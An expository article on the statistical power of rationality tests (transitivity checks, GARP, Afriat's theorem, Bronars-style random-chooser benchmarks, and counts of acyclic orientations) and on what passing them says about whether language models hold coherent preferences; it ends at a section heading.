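# The power of rationality tests to detect incoherent values in AI systems

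## What does a rationality test check, and what does it mean for one to have power?

A rationality test checks whether a set of observed choices could have come from someone maximising a utility function. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and someone maximising it always picks the available outcome with the highest number. Economists built the first such tests for consumers, following Paul Samuelson's 1938 proposal. Since 2023, researchers have also applied them to language models to find out whether a model's preferences form something like a system of values or are just unrelated answers. A contradiction among the choices counts against a system of values. The absence of contradictions is harder to interpret, because a model with no stable values might well have produced none either. How informative it is depends on the test's power, which is the probability that the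 test detects a chooser who is incoherent in some specified way.

### Preferences, rankings and cycles

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences* (2006) treats a preference as a subjective comparison in which an agent rates X above Y. Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice alone, without reference to mental states. Most economists did not fully accept this definition, but it suits language models because their choices can be recorded, while their inner evaluations, if they have any, are disputed. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) explicitly adopt this approach in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They use "preferences" to mean that a model's behaviour looks as if an ordering had generated it, and they make no claim about the mechanism.

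Two conditions turn a collection of preferences into a ranking. Completeness means that for any two outcomes the chooser either prefers one of them or is indifferent. Transitivity means that a chooser who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, call preferences that meet both conditions "coherent". On a finite set of outcomes the two conditions are exactly what a utility function needs, a standard result that Columbia University's *Choice, Preferences and Utility* states for its economics students. The numbers carry nothing except the order. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 describe the same chooser as scores of 100, 5 and −7. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that a utility function can be missing even when the set is finite. That is a slip: the lexicographic counterexample it cites needs infinitely many options.)

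The answers to a finite set of questions of the form "X or Y?", with each pair asked at most once, fit a strict ranking exactly when they contain no cycle, that is, no chain of choices that returns to its start. A cycle rules out such a ranking because if the chooser takes A over B, B over C and C over A, a utility function would need $u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A)$, which is impossible.

Conversely, if the choices contain no cycles, we can number the options so that the chooser always picks the one with the higher number. We start at any option and move to one that the chooser picked over it, then to one picked over that, and so on. Without cycles, we never return to an earlier option, and since there are finitely many options, we must eventually reach one that never lost a comparison. We give that option the highest number, remove it, and repeat with the rest, giving each a lower number than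 the last.

The construction works even if the chooser hasn't compared some pairs, though several rankings will then usually fit. If the chooser has compared every pair, checking triads, meaning three options with all three pairs compared, is enough to detect any cycle. Any longer cycle contains a cycle of three, because the comparison between its first and third members either completes a cycle of three or gives a cycle one step shorter, which can be shortened in the same way until a cycle of three remains.

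The traditional argument against cyclic preferences is the money pump. In the encyclopedia's version, a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for each swap she likes. She starts with A, trades it for C, then C for B, then B for A, and ends up with the same stamp and 30 cents less. Critics object that the argument assumes she will keep paying for swaps whatever has happened before. Testing for cycles doesn't depend on settling this dispute, because a cycle rules out a utility function whether or not anyone can profit from it.

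### Choices from budgets

Shoppers mostly do not choose between two items. They divide money among many goods, and an economist sees the prices and the purchases. Write $p^t$ for the list of prices on occasion $t$ and $x^t$ for the bundle of goods the buyer took, so that $p^t \cdot x^s$ is what bundle $s$ would have cost at the prices of occasion $t$. If

$$p^t \cdot x^t \ge p^t \cdot x^s,$$

the buyer could have had $x^s$ and took $x^t$ instead, which reveals that $x^t$ is at least as good. If the inequality is strict, the buyer would even have had money left over. Assuming that more is better, $x^t$ must then be strictly better.

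That assumption is necessary. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, because a buyer who is indifferent between all bundles can take any of them. Pairwise tests must similarly assume that picking X over Y expresses a strict preference rather than indifference.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference, or GARP, is the budget version of "no cycles". It forbids any chain of revealed preferences that returns to its start and contains at least one strict comparison. In symbols, write $x^t\,R\,x^s$ if a chain of revealed preferences leads from $x^t$ to $x^s$. GARP requires that

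$$\text{if } x^t\,R\,x^s, \text{ then } p^s \cdot x^s \le p^s \cdot x^t.$$

This means that if the chain ranks $x^t$ at least as high as $x^s$, then $x^t$ must not have been cheaper than $x^s$ on the day the buyer chose $x^s$. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, trace the condition back to Samuelson, who compared bundles two at a time. Hendrik Houthakker extended the idea to chains in 1950, and Sydney Afriat worked out in 1967 what a finite list of purchases can establish.

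Afriat's theorem makes three statements about such a list equivalent:

1. The purchases satisfy GARP.
2. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function fits them, in the sense that each bundle has at least as much utility as anything else the buyer could have afforded.
3. There are numbers $U_t$ and positive numbers $\lambda_t$ with $U_s \le U_t + \lambda_t\, p^t \cdot (x^s - x^t)$ for every pair of occasions.

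The third statement is a system of linear inequalities, so a computer can check it quickly. $U_t$ can be read as the utility of bundle $t$, and $\lambda_t$ as the value of an extra unit of money on occasion $t$.

Two budgets are enough for a violation. Suppose a buyer has 100 points to spend on goods A and B. On the first occasion, A costs 1 point a unit and B costs 2, and the buyer spends all 100 points on 20 units of A and 40 of B. On the second occasion, the prices swap, and the buyer spends all 100 points on 40 units of A and 20 of B. The second bundle would have cost $40 + 2 \times 20 = 80$ points on the first occasion, and the first bundle would have cost $2 \times 20 + 40 = 80$ on the second. Each time, the buyer could have bought the other bundle and had 20 points left, so each bundle would have to be strictly better than the other. These choices also violate Afriat's inequalities,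 which require $U_2 \le U_1 - 20\lambda_1$ and $U_1 \le U_2 - 20\lambda_2$. Adding the two gives $0 \le -20(\lambda_1 + \lambda_2)$, which no positive $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ satisfy.

A buyer who favours whichever good is cheaper can pass the test. For example, a buyer who takes 40 of A and 30 of B on the first occasion, then 30 of A and 40 of B on the second, passes because each bundle would have cost 110 points on the other occasion, which is over budget.

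### Two ways of questioning a language model

Researchers have applied both kinds of test to language models. Mazeika and colleagues use forced choice. They describe two possible states of the world, labelled A and B, and ask the model to reply with only the letter of the one it would prefer. The 500 outcomes range from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers present each pair in both orders and pool the counts before they sample triads and look for cycles. Pooling over repetitions, wordings or orders of presentation is called aggregation. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, instead of asking repeatedly, read the probability of each answer from the model's output distribution for its first token, the first unit of text in its reply.

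The other method is to have the model divide a budget. In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 sets of 25 tasks. In each task it had 100 points to split between two commodities at randomly generated prices. Depending on the set, the commodities were two risky assets; money today and money in a month; a payment to itself and a payment to a stranger; or meat and tomatoes. In *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) ran the risky-asset and stranger-payment versions on four later models, again with 25 budgets. Both teams report the CCEI, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the choices satisfy GARP.

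Dividing a budget once gives more information about a model's preferences than making one forced choice, because it compares the chosen bundle with every other bundle the budget allowed, not just one alternative. But forced choice can cover any outcome that can be described in a sentence, including the ones people worry about, while the budget tasks are about points, money and tomatoes.

### Coherence is the null hypothesis

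In statistical terms, all these tests take coherence as the null hypothesis, the claim that stands unless the data contradict it. Passing a test therefore means only that the test did not reject coherence. For example, *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) reports that its transitivity checks passed. Taken alone, this means only that the checks found no disqualifying pattern of cycles. To judge whether the result also rules out incoherence, a reader needs to know how an incoherent model would have done on the same checks.

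Two probabilities describe a test of this kind. The false alarm rate, which statisticians call the size of the test, is the probability that it fails a coherent chooser. The rate is zero for a coherent chooser who never slips, because their choices contain no cycles or GARP violations. But real choosers do slip. If someone ranks A over B over C but gives the wrong answer on each pair with probability $e$, independently, the three answers form a cycle with probability $e(1-e)$, which is just under 5% when $e$ is 5%. A few cycles are then almost certain over hundreds of triads, so researchers tolerate some. This tolerance also lets more incoherent choosers pass.

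Power is the second probability, and it is defined only against a specified kind of incoherence, called the alternative. If $e = \tfrac12$ in the formula above, the chooser decides each comparison by coin flip. The chance of a cycle is then one in four, so that is the power of a single triad against this chooser. Against another incoherent chooser, the power could be higher, or zero.

Crawford and De Rock (2013) write in *Empirical Revealed Preference* that a pass is difficult to interpret because there are many alternatives to rational choice and no obvious benchmark among them. Economists usually settle for comparison with a consumer who picks at random from each budget, as Stephen Bronars did in 1987. For language models, *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of preferences among films, compares each model's rate of cycles with that of a fair coin, which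 represents one sort of incoherence. It also simulates choosers who hold one fixed score for each film but choose noisily, to estimate how many cycles to expect from a coherent chooser who makes occasional mistakes.

Random choice has the practical advantage that we can calculate power against it by counting choice patterns. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe a revealed preference test as a prediction that the data will fall in the region of choice patterns that pass. The area of a test is the share of all possible patterns in this region. It equals the pass rate of a uniformly random chooser, so power against that chooser is one minus the area. A single triad has eight possible answer patterns, six of which match a ranking, so the area is 3/4.

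In the two-budget example, the buyer violates GARP only by taking fewer than 33⅓ units of A on the first occasion and more than 33⅓ on the second. Someone who picks a random point on each budget line does each of these with probability 1/3, and both with probability 1/9. The area is therefore 8/9, so a buyer with no preferences would pass this test eight times out of nine.

*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) recommends GARP for evaluating AI systems partly because it is both necessary and sufficient, so once a model's choices satisfy it, no other check on those same choices could show them to be irrational. This is correct, but it is equally true of the two-budget test, which has a power of only 1/9. GARP detects any irrationality that the choices show, but they may show very little, so the test's power depends on which questions the model is asked.

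### What a pass does to a belief

Suppose an observer gives a system a 50% chance of being coherent before the test, and suppose that a coherent system always passes. An incoherent one passes with probability one minus the power. By Bayes' rule, the probability of coherence after a pass is

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,(1 - \text{power})} = \frac{1}{2 - \text{power}}.$$

With a power of 0.1, roughly that of the two-budget test, the probability that a system is coherent after passing is about 53%, and the observer has learned almost nothing. With a power of 0.95, it is about 95%. The system behaved the same way in both cases, and the probabilities differ only because an incoherent system would be more likely to fail the second test. In this simplified set-up, a failure reduces the probability to zero whatever the power.

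The power in that formula has to be an average over the kinds of incoherence the observer thinks possible. Suppose the observer's 50% credence in incoherence is split equally between coin-flipping, which the test catches 95% of the time, and a defect the test never catches. The average power is then 0.475, and a pass raises the probability of coherence to only about 66%. A test with excellent power against random choice can therefore still leave a lot of doubt if the system was more likely to be incoherent in some other way.

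### Three ways to have incoherent values

In these tests, an AI system's values are incoherent if no single ranking of the outcomes can explain how it is disposed to choose, even allowing for random errors. At least three things fit that description.

**Cyclic rankings.** A system's preferences may be stable and still form a cycle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from 1987 with three boxes, each holding a red, a green and a blue Christmas ornament. A person prefers box 1 to box 2 because its red ornament is nicer and the others are equally attractive. They prefer box 2 to box 3 for its green ornament, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue one. Someone who compares the boxes this way will give the same three answers every time, and those answers will always form a cycle. Transitivity tests check directly for this kind of incoherence.

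**A model's choices can depend on features irrelevant to the outcomes**, such as which option comes first. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between financial assets. The models' choices were perfectly or almost perfectly transitive, but moving an asset to another place in the menu could change the value a model attached to it. Wasson and colleagues gave five models moral dilemmas in six bands of severity and reversed the order of the two options. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and band, the reversal changed the ranking of moral principles or the pattern of violations.

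A rationality test can detect incoherence only if some changes to a question leave the outcomes the same. If "the parrot, listed first" and "the parrot, listed second" are different outcomes, then preferring the parrot only when it is listed first is not incoherent. If every difference in the question made a different outcome, almost every set of answers would fit some utility function, and the test could detect almost no incoherence.

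A system may also have a consistent ranking each time it answers, but not always the same one. Chawla and colleagues propose this for language models, which learn from text by millions of authors with incompatible values. In their example, GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, was asked repeatedly whom a runaway car should hit. It tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. This apparent cycle could equally come from one cyclic ranking or from several consistent rankings used on different occasions. Chawla and colleagues find that a mixture of rankings often predicts the models' choices better than a single noisy ranking.

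This follows from the voting paradox. Suppose a system holds the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, each a third of the time. Two of the three rankings place A above B, two place B above C, and two place C above A, so the majority answers form a cycle although no single ranking does. If the system draws a fresh ranking for every question, asking about each pair once produces a cycle with probability 1/3, but if it keeps one ranking for the whole session, the probability is zero.

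Wasson and colleagues therefore test separately for one fixed ranking with errors and for a random utility model, in which utilities vary from one choice to the next, so the system in effect samples from several rankings. They also mention an argument that a model serving many different users ought to accommodate several sets of moral commitments, in which case a mixture of rankings would be a design goal, not a defect. Such a mixture would still not be a single utility function, but aggregating choices can make it look like one. For example, if a system ranks A over B over C on 60% of occasions and C over B over A on the other 40%, its majority choices over enough repetitions will almost always fit the first ranking perfectly.

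## How did economists discover that almost anyone could pass?

Average choices can look like those of one consistent chooser even when no ranking of the options produced them. Gary Becker showed this in *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962). He imagined consumers who pick a random point on their budget line, with every point equally likely. On average, these consumers buy less of a good when its price rises, as utility maximisers are supposed to do.

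### Becker's random shoppers

Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, proves the result in a few lines. Suppose a buyer with income $I$ spends a random fraction $\alpha$ of it on good $x$ and the rest on good $y$. If the average fraction is $\bar\alpha$, the average purchases are

$$\bar{x} = \frac{\bar\alpha I}{p_x}, \qquad \bar{y} = \frac{(1-\bar\alpha) I}{p_y}.$$

When $p_x$ rises, $\bar{x}$ falls, because the same average spending buys fewer units. These averages are what someone maximising the utility function $x^{\bar\alpha}y^{1-\bar\alpha}$ would buy. Becker's argument relied on every point being equally likely, but Peck's works for any distribution of $\alpha$, provided the distribution doesn't change with prices.

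For example, suppose a random buyer has 100 points and each good costs 1 point per unit. The buyer averages 50 units of each. If the price of $x$ doubles, average purchases of $x$ fall to 25. Part of that fall happens because the buyer has become poorer, so economists also consider a buyer whose income rises to 150 points, enough to afford the old average bundle at the new prices. The average is then 37.5 units of $x$, still below 50. Sundstrom (2014) explains that the fall comes from the change in which bundles the buyer can afford.

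Becker concluded that households behave "as if" they were rational and also "as if" they were irrational, and that the main evidence for the first description supports the second equally well (quoted in Murray, *Gary Becker's irrational agents still find an equilibrium*, 2024). He meant this as a defence of standard economics, since its predictions about markets would hold even if its account of individuals were wrong. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues instead that if budgets alone make demand curves slope down, downward-sloping demand is no reason to believe that anyone maximises utility.

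The essay's reading is the one that matters for testing rationality. It also applies to individuals, because Peck's averages can describe one buyer choosing many times as well as many buyers each choosing once. A random chooser would almost certainly pass GARP if a researcher tested the averages of its budget divisions over enough repetitions.

### Thirty years of American consumption

Hal Varian developed Afriat's theorem into a practical test and in 1982 found that aggregate American consumption since the Second World War passed it. The workshop slides *A Three Stage Experimental Test of Revealed Preference* (2010) describe the implied consumer as having spent some 30 years walking up an income expansion path, the line of bundles a consumer buys as income grows and prices stay fixed. *Nonparametric Tests of Utility Maximization and Weak Separability* (Swofford and Whitney, 1987) found that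 quarterly American data on consumption, leisure and monetary assets were also consistent with utility maximisation.

These results are weak evidence that a whole country chose like one coherent person, because a country whose income keeps growing has few opportunities to choose inconsistently. Suppose total spending rises by 5% in a year and no price rises by more than 4%. Everything affordable last year is affordable this year with money left over, so this year's budget line lies entirely outside last year's. This year's bundle can be revealed preferred to last year's, but never the reverse, because this year's bundle was unaffordable last year. If every budget lies outside the one before, each revealed preference runs from a later year to an earlier one, so they cannot form a cycle.

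Budget lines cross only if the price of at least one good grows faster than total spending while the price of another grows more slowly. In *Non-Parametric Engel Curves and Revealed Preference*, Blundell, Browning and Crawford observe that in aggregate data, incomes often grow so much, and relative prices change so little, that the lines rarely cross. A failed test would also be hard to interpret, because it could come from adding together households that are each coherent but want different things.

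A violation is possible only if the budget lines cross, and its likelihood depends on where they cross. Andreoni, Gillen and Harbaugh (2013), in *The Power of Revealed Preference Tests*, illustrate this with pairs of budgets for dividing money between oneself and someone else. If the lines meet only at the corners, a violation is possible but extremely unlikely. If they cross far from the divisions people tend to choose, the test has little chance of detecting violations by those people, even if it would often detect them in someone choosing at random.

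### Bronars's method

Bronars (1987), in *The Power of Nonparametric Tests of Preference Maximization*, used Becker's random consumer to measure how much a pass like Varian's was worth. The method needs only the budgets:

1. Keep the prices and total spending from each occasion and ignore what the buyer bought.
2. On each budget, draw a random share of spending for every good, so that all divisions of the money are equally likely. One way is to draw a number from an exponential distribution for each good and divide each number by their sum.
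3. Turn the shares into quantities by multiplying by total spending and dividing by price.
4. Check whether the complete set of invented purchases satisfies GARP.
5. Repeat many times. The fraction of sets that fail is the estimated power.

With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of the estimate is at most half a percentage point, so the simulation adds little uncertainty. The choice of random consumer matters much more. Bronars considered two others besides Becker's. One gives every good the same average share but splits the money more evenly than Becker's does, and the other spends in shares that vary randomly around those real buyers chose.

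Andreoni and colleagues applied all three to two experiments. In one, subjects divided money between themselves and another person. In the other, they traded off the size of a prize against the probability of winning it. The table gives the percentage of choosers who violate GARP.

| Chooser | Giving experiment | Risk experiment |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random, all divisions equally likely | 75% | 91% |
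| Random, equal average shares, less uneven splits | 59% | 80% |
| Random, centred on the subjects' average choices | 44% | 86% |
| Actual subjects | 9% | 44% |

The subjects violated GARP much less often than any of the random choosers, so weak budgets alone don't explain their consistency. But the power of the giving experiment is 75% against Becker's random choosers and 44% against another kind. Tolerating small mistakes lowers the power further. If choosers fail only when their CCEI is below 0.95, the test catches 59% of Becker's random choosers instead of 75% in the giving experiment, and 80% instead of 91% in the risk experiment.

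The risk experiment gets higher figures mainly because it used more budgets. Aizcorbe (1991), in *A Lower Bound for the Power of Nonparametric Tests*, shows algebraically, without simulation, how power grows with the number of budgets. Comparisons that share a bundle are not independent, so the bound uses only sets of comparisons that are. The two-budget test with swapped prices catches a random buyer one time in nine, so five separate pairs like that would catch the buyer with probability at least $1 - (8/9)^5 \approx 0.45$, and 20 pairs with at least 0.9. These are lower bounds because choices from different pairs can also contradict each other.

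*Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory*, by Moscati and Tubaro, traces this change in the role of Becker's random consumer and surveys six experiments that use it as the alternative to rational choice. Moscati and Tubaro argue that Becker's "as if" defence is weak and has had a bad influence on how economists design such experiments.

### One experiment, very different tests

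Power can vary enormously even between tests that use the same subjects and budgets. In *Revealing Choice Bracketing*, Ellis and Freeman (2020) had people divide tokens between two assets, or between two strangers, sometimes from two accounts at once. They wanted to know whether people treat two accounts as one combined budget or decide each separately. For every test, they calculated how often random choices would pass if zero, one or two errors were allowed, where an error means moving one token within an account.

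| Test | No errors | One error | Two errors |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Same choice when an 11-option account appears twice | 0.091 | 0.256 | 0.405 |
| Same choice in every repeated account | 0.0005 | 0.004 | 0.014 |
| Consistent combined purchases in two rounds | 0.427 | 0.517 | 0.591 |
| All choices fit one account-by-account ranking | 0.0000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000008 |

Counting explains the first two rows. A random chooser who sees the same 11 options twice picks the same one with probability 1/11, or 0.091. In the experiment, one 11-option account appeared three times and one 17-option account twice, so the probability of repeating every choice is $(1/11)^2 \times 1/17$, or about 0.0005. If the first test allows two errors, a random chooser can pass by landing within two tokens of the earlier choice, which more than quadruples the pass rate.

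Like Varian's, the combined-purchases test is weak because its budgets only partly overlap. It compares two rounds, and six of the 15 possible divisions in the second pass whatever the person chose in the first, because the person could not have afforded those bundles in the first round.

The test in the last row also assumes that people care equally about the two assets or the two strangers. In the asset version, 23 of 99 subjects passed it with no errors, although a random chooser would pass about once in ten million attempts. Only 13 passed the combined-purchases test, which a random chooser passes 43% of the time. Pass rates alone would make these two results look fairly similar.

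Tolerating errors can also affect people and random choosers very differently. Allowing two errors in the combined-purchases test raised the pass rate for random choosers from 0.43 to 0.59, but the number of subjects who passed rose from 13 to 87.

### More goods make the test easier

Crawford and Tian (2026), in *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions*, prove that a random chooser is more likely to satisfy GARP when there are more goods, even though dividing a budget among 20 goods seems harder than dividing it between two. They measure this with the area, which is the random chooser's pass rate.

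Crawford and Tian's first example has two goods and two budget lines that cross. Choices violate GARP only if they fall on a particular segment of each line, so the area, which is the share of possible choices that pass, is 40/49, or about 0.82. Swapping prices of 3 and 4 points between two occasions would give this figure, since a random buyer lands on each of these segments with probability 3/7, and $1 - (3/7)^2 = 40/49$. When Crawford and Tian add a third good, the budget lines become triangles, the segments become regions of those triangles, and the area rises to about 0.95.

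The earlier example with swapped prices of 1 and 2 shows why this happens. It can be extended to any even number of goods, with half costing 1 point and the other half 2 points on the first occasion, and the prices swapped on the second. The buyer violates GARP only by spending less than a third of the money on the cheaper half both times. With two goods, a random buyer spends that little on a given occasion with probability 1/3, so the area is 8/9. The probability falls to about 0.14 with ten goods and about 0.065 with 20, which raises the area to 0.98 and above 0.995.

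The buyer is just as random as before, but random spending on many goods tends to even out. Crawford and Tian point out that the same thing happens with coins, where two flips often come up all heads but a large number nearly always gives about half heads. The share of money going to the cheaper half likewise settles near one half, and a violation occurs only if it is well below that.

### The theorem and its assumptions

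To state the general result, first divide each price by total spending on that occasion. Let $\rho_{ij}^k$ be this adjusted price of good $k$ on occasion $i$ divided by its adjusted price on occasion $j$, and let $w_j^k$ be the share of spending that good $k$ received on occasion $j$. The buyer could have afforded bundle $j$ on occasion $i$ exactly when

$$\sum_k \rho_{ij}^k\, w_j^k \le 1.$$

The left side is an average of the price ratios, weighted by what the buyer spent on each good. In the swapped-price example, half the ratios are 2 and half are ½, so their unweighted average is 1.25. The weighted average can be 1 or less only if the buyer spends much more on the goods with low ratios than on the others.

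Every possible cycle contains at least one link like this. Around a cycle of occasions, the price ratios for any single good multiply to 1, because its price ends where it began. Suppose we take the unweighted average of the ratios over all goods on each link. Unless each link's ratios are the same for every good, these averages multiply to more than 1, so at least one of them must exceed 1. On that link, the buyer's spending must be lopsided in one particular direction, and random spending on many goods is rarely lopsided in that way.

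Crawford and Tian make two assumptions. All the price ratios stay between fixed limits $a$ and $b$, however many goods there are. And price differences do not fade away as goods are added: in every possible cycle, some link has an average ratio of at least $1 + \varepsilon$, for a fixed positive $\varepsilon$. Then, for $T$ occasions and $K$ goods, the area satisfies

$$A_K \ge 1 - C_T\, e^{-c_1 K}, \qquad c_1 = \frac{\varepsilon^2}{4(b-a)^2},$$

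where $C_T$ is the number of possible cycles among the occasions. $C_T$ grows very quickly, reaching about a million for ten occasions, but it does not depend on the number of goods. With $T$ fixed, the exponential term therefore wins in the end, and the area approaches 1.

A second proof starts from Afriat's inequalities. With many goods, the random coefficients in those inequalities stay close to their averages, and at the averages some solution satisfies every inequality by a margin. This gives a similar bound with $T(T-1)$ in place of $C_T$, which for ten occasions means 90 instead of about a million. However, the exponential part of the bound shrinks more slowly.

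The formula is a poor guide to any particular test. For the swapped-price example with 20 goods, it guarantees an area of at least about 0.13, while the true area is above 0.995. The theorem guarantees that the area approaches 1 as the number of goods grows, but not that every extra good raises it. Simulation is needed to find how many goods it takes to get close to 1 with realistic prices.

### Grocery prices and attempted remedies

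Crawford and Tian based their simulations on scanner data covering nearly a million transactions by 2,100 Denver-area households between 1993 and 1995. They measured how widely prices varied relative to weekly spending, then drew artificial budgets with about the same spread and simulated random choices from those budgets.

With ten budgets, the area passes 0.9 at nine goods and 0.95 at 11. Doubling the number of budgets to 20 raises these thresholds only to 13 and 15 goods, and even with 50 budgets the area reaches 0.95 by 20 goods. Reducing the spread of prices helps more than adding budgets, because budgets that are similar but not identical cross more often. With 25 budgets, the area reaches 0.9 at 14 goods, but halving the spread raises that to 42.

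They then tried to restore the test's power by assuming more about preferences. Weak separability assumes that goods fall into groups, and that a buyer's ranking of bundles within one group does not depend on what the buyer has from the others. Additive separability also assumes that total utility is the sum of a utility for each group. With 24 goods and ten budgets, the area is 0.9996 without either assumption. Dividing the goods into three groups of eight reduces it to 0.73 under weak separability and 0.66 under additive separability. Six groups of four reduce it to 0.07 and 0.005, respectively. The weak-separability figures are upper bounds because Crawford and Tian checked only some of the conditions it implies.

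These gains are large, but the test is now testing a different hypothesis. A buyer whose taste for bread depends on how much wine is in the house could fail it and still have a valid utility function. Passing would be strong evidence against random choice, but a buyer who fails might be incoherent or might just not divide goods into those groups.

The other possible remedy is to use better budgets. A standard design from laboratory experiments draws random budgets within a fixed range and discards the smallest ones. With 25 budgets and 20 goods, this design has an area of 0.60, compared with 0.99 for budgets based on the grocery data. That is a big improvement, but a random chooser still passes more than half the time.

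An adaptive design, which makes each new budget pass through the bundle the subject has just chosen, did worse than the grocery benchmark. With 20 budgets and ten goods, its area was 0.97, compared with 0.77 for the benchmark. The design should make the budgets cross near the subject's choices, but an extreme price can push the next budget so far inwards or outwards that it crosses the others less. Crawford and Tian recommend the design only where prices vary little or the experimenter orders the budgets carefully.

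### Many goods are not the same as complex outcomes

In the theorem, the number of goods is the number of things the chooser divides a budget among, not the number of features an outcome has. In the forced choices that Mazeika and colleagues used, the model has two possible answers whether the descriptions run to five words or five hundred, so a coin-flipper is equally likely to produce a cycle. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that forced choices between complex outcomes are a weak test. Nor does it show that the budget tasks Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 were weak, because each had only two commodities.

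It does apply to a system that spreads a limited resource over many uses, such as an AI agent dividing its working time among 20 projects. If the value of time on each project varied as much as the Denver grocery prices, ten divisions would almost certainly satisfy GARP even if the agent chose them at random. Observing more divisions would improve the test only slowly.

Incoherent choosers who are not uniformly random may fail much more often. In the swapped-price example, a buyer who always spends three-quarters of the money on the more expensive half of the goods violates GARP however many goods there are. Real people can fail with many goods too. Andreoni and colleagues describe a 1997 experiment by Reinhard Sippel in which 57% of subjects violated GARP when choosing among eight goods under ten budgets, although very few of the violations were severe.

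## How often would coin flips look consistent in pairwise comparisons?

Finding out how often a random chooser would pass usually takes a simulation when the test uses budgets. When it uses forced choices between pairs, the format researchers use most with language models, we can often count instead. Someone who flips a coin for each of $m$ comparisons is equally likely to give any of the $2^m$ possible sets of answers, so the area is the share of those sets that contain no cycle.

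### Comparing every pair

There are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs among $n$ options. Each ranking of the options corresponds to exactly one set of answers, and no two rankings share a set, because they must disagree about at least one pair. Since there are $n!$ rankings, coin flips fit a ranking perfectly with probability

$$\frac{n!}{2^{n(n-1)/2}}.$$

| Options | Comparisons | Chance that coin flips fit a ranking | Triads | Average number of cyclic triads |
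|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 3 | 3 | 75% | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 6 | 37.5% | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 11.7% | 10 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 15 | 2.2% | 20 | 5 |
| 7 | 21 | 0.24% | 35 | 8.75 |
| 8 | 28 | 0.015% | 56 | 14 |
| 10 | 45 | 0.00001% | 120 | 30 |

The probability falls quickly as options are added. An eighth option, for example, multiplies the number of rankings by 8 but the number of possible answer sets by $2^7 = 128$. A complete set of comparisons among seven options already has a power of 99.76% against coin flips.

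However, requiring a perfect ranking is too strict for coherent choosers who sometimes make mistakes. Someone with a 5% chance of error on each pair gets all 45 comparisons among ten options right only about 10% of the time. If the only mistake is between neighbours in the ranking, the answers still fit a slightly different ranking, but a single mistake on any other pair creates a cycle. Researchers therefore usually report the share of triads that are cyclic, which averages 25% for coin flips however many options there are.

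Taking the majority of 11 fair coin flips for each pair doesn't make the choices look more consistent than a single flip would. The majority is equally likely to favour either option, so a quarter of the triads are still cyclic on average. By contrast, the average of many random budget divisions does look like the choice of a utility maximiser.

### Comparisons that cannot fail

A list of 500 outcomes has 124,750 pairs, so researchers often ask about only some of them. The area then depends on which pairs they choose. If we draw each outcome as a dot and each comparison as a line between two dots, the answers can form a cycle only if the lines form a closed loop. If there is no loop, the area is 1. For example, comparing one reference outcome with each of the other 499 creates no loop, so every possible set of 499 answers fits a ranking.

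If the comparisons contain a single loop of length $k$, only two of the $2^k$ answer patterns around it are cycles, one in each direction. Coin flips therefore pass with probability $1 - 2^{1-k}$, which is 75% for a loop of three, 87.5% for a loop of four and 99.8% for a loop of ten. Comparisons outside the loop don't affect this probability.

Most designs contain several overlapping loops. Their area can be found by treating each line as an arrow from the chosen option to the rejected one. An acyclic orientation is a way of directing all the arrows without creating a cycle, so the area is the number of acyclic orientations divided by $2^m$. Stanley (1973), in *Acyclic orientations of graphs*, showed how to find that number from the chromatic polynomial, a formula for the number of ways to colour the dots with $k$ colours so that no line joins two dots of the same colour. Setting $k = -1$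 and ignoring the sign gives the number of acyclic orientations. For a triad, the polynomial is $k(k-1)(k-2)$, which equals $-6$ at $k = -1$, matching the triad's six acyclic orientations.

Stanley's proof also gives a rule for calculating the number of acyclic orientations directly. For any comparison, this number is the count without that comparison plus the count with its two options merged into one. The rule works because whenever the answers to the other comparisons contain no cycle, at least one answer to this comparison creates no cycle either. Both answers avoid a cycle exactly when merging the two options would create none.

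Suppose four options, A to D, are compared around a square, in the pairs AB, BC, CD and DA. Removing DA leaves a chain of three comparisons with eight acyclic patterns, and merging D with A leaves a triad with six. The total is 14 acyclic patterns out of 16, or 87.5%, which matches the loop formula. The diagonal AC adds a fifth comparison. Without it there are 14 acyclic patterns, and merging A with C leaves two distinct comparisons with four patterns, so the total is 18 out of 32, or 56%. Adding the other diagonal completes the set of six comparisons and lowers the acyclic share to 37.5%.

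The first three comparisons gave the test no power, while the fifth raised its power from 12.5% to 44%. Other arrangements of the same number of questions can give more or less power. For large designs, the number of steps in Stanley's rule can double with each comparison, so it is easier to simulate coin flips and check them for cycles.

Incomplete designs also contain few complete triads. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) studied language models that compare pairs of people to decide who should get housing services or emergency care first. They point out that if researchers include each pair with probability $p$, all three pairs of a given triad appear with probability $p^3$. With 10% of pairs, one triad in a thousand is complete, which leaves about 20,700 complete triads in a list of 500 options but about four in a list of 30. The cycle rate among complete triads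 is an unbiased estimate of the rate in the full set, but it is very imprecise with only four triads. Checking only complete triads also misses longer cycles, which can occur without any cyclic triad when some pairs are missing.

### Triads that the first two answers settle

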